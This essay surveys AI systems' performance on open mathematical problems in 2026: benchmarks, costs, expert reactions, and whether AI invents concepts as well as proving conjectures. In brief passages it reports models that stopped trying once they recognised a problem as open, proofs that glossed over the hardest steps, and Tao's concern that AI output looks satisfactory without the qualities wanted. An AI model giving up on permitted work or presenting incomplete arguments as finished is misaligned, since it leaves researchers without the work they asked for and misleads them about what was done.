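Siege submitted only five answers, three of which were correct. MerLean uses GPT-6 Astra but did worse than that model alone, so extra software does not always help. ProofCouncil's software did help, but it cost \$1,888 for all ten problems, compared with \$36 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference is about \$926 for each additional correct answer.

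ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That is a small difference in a test of ten. A system that solves half of all such problems would still get seven or more right with probability

$$\frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{1024} \approx 17\%.$$

OpenAI's rise from five to seven could therefore be luck, although the third round allowed problems with longer proofs.

### Tests on Erdős's problems

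Bloom's list of Erdős problems marks hundreds of questions as open, but some have already been answered. A January 2026 study used Google's Gemini to screen 700 conjectures marked open, and experts then checked the promising answers. Jiang and colleagues report that 13 of the 700 conjectures had answers. Eight answers were already in the literature and five, or 0.7% of the 700, seemed to be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts only four new ones. The study separated new answers from existing ones, which OpenAI had not done when it announced GPT-5's ten "solutions" in October 2025 but did in its later write-up, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

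*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., May 2026) reports that, when every answer had to be a Lean proof, the best agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom looked more closely and found that the nine were formal statements taken from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

Bloom had often criticised people for measuring AI against his list, since many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. FrontierMath Erdős is his attempt at a fairer test. He chose the problems he considered most difficult and interesting from 652 open ones, and these became 68 formal conjectures. An answer to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of \$300, a limit of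 72 hours and no internet access, and had to produce a Lean proof that passed comparator.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. The whole run had a budget of about \$20,000, or roughly \$10,000 per solution. That is in the same range as the cost estimates for OpenAI's October results, even though every FrontierMath Erdős solution also had to be formalised.

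Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and its total rose to five. One of the three additions was the first problem on Bloom's list, which dates from 1931. It asks how small the numbers in a set can be if no two different selections from the set have the same total. The set $\{1, 2, 4, 8\}$ has this property, and so does $\{3, 5, 6, 7\}$, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that there is a fixed $c > 0$ such that the largest number $N$ in any such set of $n$ numbers satisfies

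$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n.$$

People had found sets with $N$ around $0.22 \cdot 2^n$. GPT-6 Astra proved that $N$ can be smaller than any fixed fraction of $2^n$, so the conjecture is false. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

These attempts cost more than \$220,000 in total. They included 172 attempts on 56 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra never resolved, which suggests that many of the best Erdős problems were still well beyond that model. The October release does not include this kind of record of failures.

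A fixed budget makes the comparison between models fair, but it can hide what they could prove with more money. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates that the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost \$15 million or more, at least 50,000 times the FrontierMath Erdős budget for one conjecture. Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then use up its budget formalising background that Mathlib lacks.

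### Conjectures drawn at random

Famous problems and those that benchmark designers pick are unusual. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead drew 200 conjectures at random from mathematics papers posted since February, each from a different paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried them all, then two stronger models worked on those that remained, with access to the earlier attempts. Together the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The median cost of a first attempt was about \$0.97.

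A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer reviewed it, but no expert did. The review passed 84% of the answers, which would mean about 105 of the 200 conjectures were resolved. The true figure could be much lower, because a model may miss the same mistakes when reviewing an answer as it did when writing it.

Many of the answers were also less impressive than you might expect from the total. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review, the reviewing model classed about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some refuted only the literal wording of a conjecture, such as a network with a single point and the group with only one element. The people who posed those conjectures had probably just forgotten to exclude such cases, and would add a condition and go on asking the same question.

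Counterexamples made up 56% of the proposed answers, compared with about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most discussed problems. This may be because authors test a new conjecture on relatively few cases, whereas people have looked for counterexamples to famous ones for decades. The high success rate therefore gives little reason to expect that AI will soon solve the famous problems.

### What the tests miss

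All these tests begin with a question that somebody else has chosen. The First Proof organisers consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but wrote in June that they had no concrete proposals for measuring it. Even their lemmas test only part of the work, because a mathematician had already realised that proving each one would help with a larger theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas "is often much more difficult than proving them".

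Partial progress is also hard to score. Suppose a model showed that an Erdős conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture. This would explain why nobody can prove the Erdős conjecture, so many mathematicians would consider work on it finished for now, but the result would count as a failure on FrontierMath Erdős.

First Proof's referees assess how well a proof is explained, which a Lean check does not. In the third round, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. In June, they had noticed that AI systems glossed over the hardest steps, much the same fault that Tao noticed.

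### What only experts can judge

A program can check a proof against a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the one people care about. This can be difficult, as it was for problem 741, one of those that Chaudhuri and colleagues reported as resolved. The problem refers to the "density" of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share keeps fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density is still open. Bloom's website marks the problem as solved, though someone who meant lower density could reasonably disagree.

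Experts also judge how much an answer matters. Bloom calls AI's solutions to three of Erdős's problems, including the unit distance conjecture, "a watershed moment", because all three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. He does not say this of the obscure problems AI has solved, although they count equally in any total. The importance of Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is less clear. It is in three dimensions, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains wide open.

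Judging how new an idea is is even harder. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the Erdős conjectures in all six of its attempts. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs amounted to three distinct arguments, but they expect a proper opinion to take time. They also warn that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famously difficult problem, so the proof of an important result may contain little that is new.

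### Reactions to the October results

Two days after OpenAI released its 722 papers, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short responses from mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field, including one that Wu had tried many times to solve with ChatGPT, without success.

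OpenAI's model solved two seemingly unrelated problems with a technique that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant part of mathematics. Roman Sauer recognised the technique as a favourite and called the solutions "deeply creative". In July, Epoch AI had described even the most impressive AI results so far as applications of known techniques. Sauer's example also fits that description, so the disagreement is partly about words. Sauer himself says that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them repeatedly. If it is creative for a person to use one where nobody expected it to work, the same should hold for AI. Epoch AI is watching for a rarer case, in which AI builds a new theory to solve a problem.

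People also disagreed about what the results mean for mathematicians. Nicholas Williams wrote that the goal must always be human understanding, and that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. But Williams felt that an era was ending, because the ability to solve problems no longer sets mathematicians apart. Aaronson had gone further in September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again, and he complained about people who dismiss each new result and promise to be impressed by the next one.

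Henry Wilton cared a great deal about at least thirteen of the solved problems, but was angry about how OpenAI had published the solutions. Wilton compared the release to a tsunami that mathematicians had no time to prepare for, and objected that the papers named no authors and had not gone to journals. Wilton also estimated that checking and digesting the proofs would take months. OpenAI says it took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results, which partly answers Wilton's criticism.

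The respondents gave their gut feelings, as the blog's hosts had asked, and nobody had had time to read more than a few of the papers. Their reactions are therefore good evidence that the problems were important, which specialists had known for years, but weak evidence that the solutions were correct or original.

### How reliable are the experts?

Experts have repeatedly underestimated what AI would do next. When Epoch AI launched its open problems, it found that models "don't show much promise" on them and sometimes stopped trying once they had identified a problem as open. Within months, AI had helped to solve two of the problems that looked hardest. Wu had expected something like the October release to come about a year later than it did. Aaronson admits he was wrong about how soon AI would become civilisation's greatest challenge. Most of the dated forecasts about famous conjectures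 also underestimated AI.

Someone who forecasts poorly can still judge a finished proof well, because the two skills are separate. Bloom, for example, spent months explaining why AI's successes on his list meant less than people thought, but changed his assessment when AI solved problems he already knew were important.

A more serious worry is that people may change their minds about a problem's importance once AI has solved it. In October, Wu noticed some mathematicians claiming that the solved problems in their own fields had not been so important after all. The best protection is to record the judgement in advance, as Bloom did for his 68 conjectures and Epoch AI's contributors did with their ratings. A problem already rated a "major advance" is then hard to downgrade after AI solves it.

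Ties to AI companies could bias judgements the other way. First Proof barred its problem contributors from working for AI companies during the second round. But its foundation accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests. OpenAI is also the only organisation to have bought access to Epoch AI's checking programs. Tao was a principal investigator on a system from his university that First Proof tested in June. Blind refereeing limits the effect of such ties, because referees cannot easily favour a system they cannot identify, but reactions on blogs are not blind.

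Many mathematicians also fear for their profession. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning mathematics. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June the International Mathematical Union endorsed a declaration accusing AI companies of using published research without consent and bypassing peer review. Fear might lead someone to belittle AI's results, or to understate how much will be left for people to do. Wilton's judgement that the solved problems matter is more credible because it comes from one of OpenAI's harshest critics.

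### A 940-page proof and its AI readers

On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a different proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the proof with the help of different AI models.

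A problem reported by a model doesn't necessarily refute a proof, since the gap may be easy to repair or the disputed step may be correct. But a specific objection is much easier to assess than a 940-page proof, because Conrad or Masullo can check the disputed step. AI can therefore be useful to a referee even when nobody would trust it to declare a whole proof correct.

Of the two proofs that appeared that day, Alpöge's was far too long for anyone to read, but Lean's kernel could check every line within about a day. Masullo's was in ordinary mathematical prose, which no kernel could certify, so its acceptance depended on experts with months to spend on it. If AI can reliably find mistakes in such drafts within hours, experts will be able to spend more of those months working out whether the ideas are new and where else they might apply.

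## Is resolving conjectures the same as building mathematics?

Resolving conjectures is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians also build theories by inventing the concepts and general frameworks that let them state conjectures. AI resolved many famous conjectures in 2026, and people have already built on some of its methods, but there is no clear example yet of an AI system inventing a concept that mathematicians have adopted. A long list of solved problems is therefore not enough to establish Claim 3, that AI does every part of mathematical work better than any person. Noam Brown made this point about OpenAI's own model in August.

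### How a question about equations led to groups

Schoolchildren learn a formula for solving quadratic equations. By 1545 Italian mathematicians had similar formulas for equations of degree three and four, using only arithmetic and roots such as square and cube roots. Nobody could find one for degree five, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for every equation of that degree. Abel's proof settled the question by the standard of claim 2.

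Some equations of degree five do have solutions of this kind, however. One solution of $x^5 = 2$ is simply the fifth root of 2. Évariste Galois, who died after a duel in 1832 at the age of 20, found a way to tell which equations these are. He looked at how one can rearrange an equation's solutions. For example, the equation

$$(x^2 - 2)(x^2 - 3) = 0$$

has the solutions $\sqrt2$, $-\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$. There are 24 ways to rearrange four things, but Galois allowed only those that keep every relation between the solutions true, as long as the relation uses only fractions as coefficients. The square of $\sqrt2$ is 2, so $\sqrt2$ can change places with $-\sqrt2$, whose square is also 2, but not with $\sqrt3$. This leaves four rearrangements: change nothing, swap the first pair, swap the second pair, or swap both pairs. Doing two of them in a row always gives another of the four,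 so they form a group, like the rotations of a cube.

If we also allow $\sqrt2$ as a coefficient, the rearrangements must leave it fixed, so only two remain. Allowing $\sqrt3$ as well leaves one. Galois proved that an equation can be solved with roots exactly when its group can shrink to a single rearrangement in steps of a certain kind. Each step must divide the size of the group by a prime number, and the smaller group must be "normal", which roughly means that relabelling the solutions by any allowed rearrangement leaves the smaller group unchanged.

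| Equation | Size of the group at each step | Solvable with roots? |
|---|---|---|
| $x^5 - 2 = 0$ | 20, 10, 5, 1 | Yes |
| $x^5 - x - 1 = 0$ | 120, 60, then no further step | No |

The group of 60 has the same structure as the rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. It is a finite simple group, meaning its only smaller normal subgroup is the trivial one, so the process stops there.

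The idea of a group soon had little to do with equations. Arthur Cayley defined groups in general in 1854. Felix Klein used them in 1872 to classify different kinds of geometry, and in 1918 Emmy Noether showed that symmetries of physical laws lead to conserved quantities such as energy. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the new concepts may have mattered more than Abel's theorem about equations of degree five, but a list of solved problems would record only the theorem.

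Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, describe the difference using a scheme by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He divides mathematical practice into five parts:

- $L$, the language and concepts;
- $S$, the statements that mathematicians accept;
- $R$, the accepted ways of reasoning;
- $Q$, the questions that mathematicians consider important;
- $M$, their standards and views about what mathematics is for.

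Resolving a conjecture adds a statement to $S$ and removes a question from $Q$. Galois's work also changed $L$ and $R$, and it eventually added many questions to $Q$ that nobody could have asked before.

### Problem solvers and theory builders

Timothy Gowers described two kinds of mathematician in his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. Theory builders tend to think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, while problem solvers tend to think the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Gowers expected most mathematicians to see some truth in both views. He wanted to defend the problem solvers, especially those in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, because others often dismissed their subject as a collection of unrelated puzzles.

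He argued that combinatorics does have general ideas, but that they are rarely theorems or definitions. One of them is that when an object is hard to construct, a random choice may do the job. Paul Erdős used this idea in 1947 for a type of question that one can ask about a party. If 100 people attend, must there be ten who all know each other or ten who are all strangers? Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other. Ten people make 45 pairs, so any particular ten are all acquainted or all strangers with probability $2 \times 2^{-45} = 2^{-44}$. The average number of such groups is therefore

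$$\binom{100}{10} \times 2^{-44} \approx 0.98,$$

where the first factor is the number of ways to choose ten people from 100. Because the average is below 1, at least one set of coin tosses must produce no such group, and the answer to the question is no. Mathematicians and computer scientists now use this method all the time, though Erdős needed no new theory to find it.

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, preferred to start with theory. In his memoir *Récoltes et semailles* he compared a hard problem to a nut that one can open with a hammer and chisel, or soak until the shell gives way almost by itself. He also described a sea that rises so slowly that nothing seems to happen, until it surrounds the object that had resisted. In a passage that Aggarwal and colleagues quote, he wrote that naming and describing things "always precedes the proofs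 and gives us the means to prove".

Some problems have needed both approaches. In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about the number of solutions that polynomial equations have in finite number systems. Grothendieck developed much of his theory to prove them. His former student Pierre Deligne proved the hardest one, an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in the early 1970s by combining Grothendieck's theory with a trick from the study of modular forms. The shortcut disappointed Grothendieck, who had hoped for a proof that would follow naturally from more general conjectures.

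In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao listed about twenty qualities that make mathematics good, including problem solving, theory, exposition and taste, and warned against pursuing only a few of them. His main example was Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975, resolving a conjecture from 1936. Hillel Furstenberg then proved it using the mathematics of systems that change over time, and Timothy Gowers later found another proof. A count of resolved conjectures would not include the two later proofs, but all three introduced tools that mathematicians used on other problems. Tao and Ben Green drew on them in 2004 to prove that the primes also contain evenly spaced sequences of every finite length.

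### The conjecture as a proxy

Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves a conjecture, although theory matters so much. In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis explains why this used to work. It is hard to judge a definition objectively, but mathematicians can usually agree on whether someone has proved a theorem. Since solving a big conjecture almost always required a new concept, the proof was good evidence that its author had found one.

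Bessis, who left research to start a machine-learning company, uses his own career as an example. He became known for proving a conjecture about certain groups of symmetries. The key ingredient of the proof was a definition from an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He calls his later self, who got the credit, a "social parasite" of the earlier self who wrote the definition.

Bessis thinks AI breaks the link between proofs and concepts because it can produce correct proofs that nobody understands. He thinks such proofs add little to mathematics, even after a program has checked them. He imagined a company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. Seven months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude released a Lean proof of 17 million lines.

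In his August essay, which cites Bessis, Tao gives a similar reason for expecting the number of solved problems to stop being a good guide to progress. He appeals to Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". He thinks AI makes the problem worse because generative AI is good at producing work that looks satisfactory without having the qualities people wanted, and because AI companies make money from results that are easy to advertise.

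In their October essay, Etingof and Gerovitch call for an end to the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete for priority and long publication lists. They want universities to judge candidates more by talks, discussions and mentoring, where it is easier to see whether someone understands the subject.

These are good reasons to stop treating a proof as evidence of a new concept, but they don't show that AI proofs lack new concepts or that AI cannot build theories. Somebody has to look at the mathematics itself to find out.

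### Do hard proofs force new concepts?

An optimist about AI could reply that AI will develop theory anyway, because some theorems are too hard to prove without it. A passage that Bessis quotes from Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist known for his definitions, gives this reply some support. Scholze says that nobody can find the right definitions "by pure thought", and that mathematicians have to find problems where progress requires a new concept.

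Fermat's Last Theorem is one such problem. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University used it as an example in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, a panel discussion recorded in July. Some early attempts to prove the theorem assumed that larger number systems have unique factorisation into primes, as the whole numbers do. This can fail. Among numbers of the form $a + b\sqrt{-5}$, with $a$ and $b$ whole numbers or their negatives,

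$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1 + \sqrt{-5})(1 - \sqrt{-5}),$$

and none of the four factors splits any further. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer found a way to restore unique factorisation, and his idea grew into a large part of modern number theory.

Barkeshli and colleagues also argue that even an AI system a billion times faster than people would need definitions that shorten its work, because some proofs would otherwise be too long for any computer to handle. The longest proof in Mathlib had about 600 lines in October 2025. With every definition and lemma replaced by what it stands for, it would have around $10^{104}$ lines. The proof grows this much because definitions build on other definitions. If each of 100 definitions uses the previous one ten times, the last one stands for $10^{100}$ copies of the first.

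But difficulty forces a system to invent those definitions only when it can't borrow existing ones or get by with repetition. It may be able to do without good definitions when repeating work takes little effort. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem repeated the same lemmas in file after file. A person would soon have looked for a better arrangement, but the agents could finish without one. Luke Sernau's team found a far more compact version of the Riemann proof, but only after Alpöge and Claude had proved the theorem.

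### Ideas that people have reused

The clearest case of people building on an AI proof began with the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The model used number fields, which are number systems such as the set of all numbers $a + b\sqrt2$, where $a$ and $b$ are fractions. A field's degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions, and the model's argument needed fields of higher and higher degree.

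About a week later Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used such fields to disprove another conjecture of Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 products. The ten powers of two from 1 to 512 have only 19 products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can have. Erdős conjectured that for a large set, the two counts cannot both be well below the maximum. If the set has $n$ members, at least one count should be close to $n^2$.

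To get a counterexample, Bloom and colleagues multiply every member of a set $P$ by every member of a set $G$. Evenly spaced numbers have few sums, and $P$ resembles them. Powers of two have few products, and $G$ resembles those. With ordinary numbers this saves very little, because the powers of two spread out so fast. In a field of degree $d$, each number has $d$ coordinates, which leaves room for many more members of $G$ close together. The resulting set $A$ has roughly $X^d$ members, for a large constant $X$, and it satisfies

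$$|A+A| \le C^d\,|A| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |AA| \le 2^{-d}\,|A|^2.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of members, $|A+A|$ the number of sums, $|AA|$ the number of products and $C$ another constant. A factor of $2^{-d}$ may not look like much, but because $|A|$ is itself about $X^d$,

$$2^{-d} \approx |A|^{-c}, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln X}.$$

The number of products therefore stays below $|A|^{2-c}$, and if $X$ is large enough, the number of sums is also far below $|A|^2$. A rough version of the calculation lowers the exponent by only 0.00000087, but any fixed reduction disproves the conjecture. This argument does not apply to the version for whole numbers, which interested Erdős most.

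Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try fields of high degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but people supplied nearly all the main ideas. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) extended the results to related problems. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) presented disproofs that an AI agent had produced, but people had already published theirs.

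Kontorovich told the panel that this sequence was the most interesting thing about the unit distance result. He hopes for a golden age in which people learn a great deal of mathematics from AI's solutions. But the original idea was not entirely new. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) traced the crucial ingredients to earlier work by several groups of number theorists in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The model contributed a new place to use them, and after that people knew to try the same fields on similar problems. This is a general idea of the kind Gowers found in combinatorics, useful even though nobody has turned it into a definition.

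Other AI proofs have supplied methods too. Manjul Bhargava and Ashay Burungale reused an idea from OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, and Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof. In Kitcher's terms, AI has made $S$ much larger, added to $R$ and given people new questions for $Q$. A change to $L$ is harder to find. Writing on 30 November, Aggarwal and colleagues thought that no AI system had yet independently produced a new concept as clear and significant as the concept of a group.

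### Rediscovering homology

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether a program could arrive at an important concept that people already know. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that for every polyhedron, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube this is $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame gives 0, because it has a hole through it. Mathematicians' attempts to explain the exceptions led to homology, which uses algebra to count holes. In modern notation,

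$$V - E + F = b_0 - b_1 + b_2,$$

where $b_0$ counts separate pieces, $b_1$ counts independent loops and $b_2$ counts enclosed hollows. A sphere gives $1 - 0 + 1 = 2$, and a ring-shaped surface gives $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$.

In the experiment, one agent proposed formulas about a collection of surfaces and another changed how much attention each surface received. An automatic prover scored the formulas. About 5.7% of the resulting statements used $b_1$. That share fell to 3.2% when the agents no longer received the prover's scores, and a search without any of this feedback produced 750 statements without finding $b_1$. These results support the view that attempts at proof help to shape concepts. However, $b_1$ is just one algebraic quantity minus another, and the researchers had given the system both. They had also chosen the surfaces, whereas Galois had nobody to prepare his problem in this way.

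The researchers then gave language models a table with eight numbers for each surface and asked for an interesting formula. All the models had learned about homology in training. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one.

One of Astra's failed answers shows how close a model can come. It correctly described every row of the table, with $3t$ edges, $2t$ faces and $t + s + 1$ vertices, where $s$ is either 1 or $-1$. From this,

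$$V - E + F = (t + s + 1) - 3t + 2t = s + 1,$$

which is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a ring. Astra had everything it needed for Euler's formula but did not mention it. By most standards Astra is much better at proving theorems than the small system, so skill at proving does not guarantee an eye for concepts. But the test was small, and a single request for an interesting formula gives a model no particular need for homology. A model that spent days trying to prove a theorem about surfaces might do better.

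### Ten criteria for discovery

In April, Barkeshli and colleagues proposed ten criteria for an AI system that discovers mathematics on its own:

1. It works in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
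5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as especially interesting.
7. It gives reasons for the selection.
8. It can produce a research programme as well as individual proofs.
9. Independent evidence, such as human judgement, supports its choices.
10. It can add its discoveries to its knowledge and continue making new ones indefinitely.

Three language models rated five specialised discovery systems against the list. All three agreed that one system, Fermat, proposes new definitions. None of the 15 ratings for the research programme was a full pass. The ratings are rough, however. The three models disagreed on whether Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve could keep making discoveries indefinitely, with one answering yes, one no and one partly. The ratings also predate the general-purpose models that proved the famous conjectures.

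One way to meet the seventh criterion is to measure how much a new definition shortens existing mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues take a formula for this from earlier work on program libraries:

$$\text{value} = \text{old length} - \text{length of the definition} - \text{new length}.$$

If a definition of 50 symbols shortens 1,000 symbols of mathematics to 600, its value is 350, which is the 400 symbols saved minus the definition's own 50. This value is useful for training because a computer can calculate it at once. But it only measures savings in mathematics that already exists. The definition of a group would probably have scored quite low in 1832, since most of the mathematics it simplifies came later.

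Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest tracking how often people use the concepts that AI introduces. Nobody seems to have done this yet for the results of 2026. People have counted the solved problems in OpenAI's 722 papers and sorted them by field, but nobody seems to have surveyed the papers' definitions. It also appears that nobody has asked a leading model to develop a subject for months with no target theorem and then had specialists judge the concepts it produced. The lack of an AI concept comparable to the mathematical group is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot invent one. It is also early, since AI's first major proofs are only about seven months old and Cayley's general definition of a group came 22 years after Galois died.

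### Theory that nobody understands

Suppose an AI system invented a powerful theory and other AI systems used it to prove important theorems, but no person could follow the theory. People disagree about whether that would count as doing mathematics.

Some consider human understanding central to mathematics. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Tao considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a program has checked it. By these standards, a theory developed by AI that nobody understood would be unfinished at best.

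The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, takes a similar position. Its working group counts understanding, clarity and judgement among the things mathematics produces, and fears that automation could permanently destroy some of this understanding. The group suggests that professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments machines find. The group does not say whether a theory without such a description is mathematics.

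The same concern came up at a Royal Society meeting in late October. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Ben Green opened the meeting by saying there was potential for a golden age, "but much of what we value is under threat".

Others leave more room for machines. Bessis calls unintelligible mathematics meaningless today because only human brains can make sense of mathematics, but he expects machines to make sense of it eventually. He thinks they too will have to reorganise their proofs into general, reusable theory. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study told the July panel that he saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. He expects AI to change what mathematicians value, so he doubts that today's values are the right test. Barkeshli and colleagues accept a separate "AI mathematics" as one form of discovery,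 though they say people ultimately care about discoveries that help or interest them.

Etingof and Gerovitch give mathematics four functions: finding fundamental truths, contributing to human culture, providing tools and developing people's minds. A theory that no person understood could reveal truths and provide tools, but it could do little for culture or for developing people's minds. Someone interested only in truths and tools could therefore accept claim 3, while anyone who includes all four functions in "doing mathematics" will reject it, however good AI becomes at working alone.

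People might eventually understand the theory, though. If AI needs compact definitions as much as people do, some of its concepts may be simple enough for us to learn. Hadari and Koberda propose investigating this by setting up separate communities of AI agents with different abilities and starting concepts, then comparing the mathematics they develop. If many of these communities developed something like the concept of a group, that concept would depend less on the human mind than people might think, and mathematicians would have more reason to expect that they could understand the agents' other discoveries.
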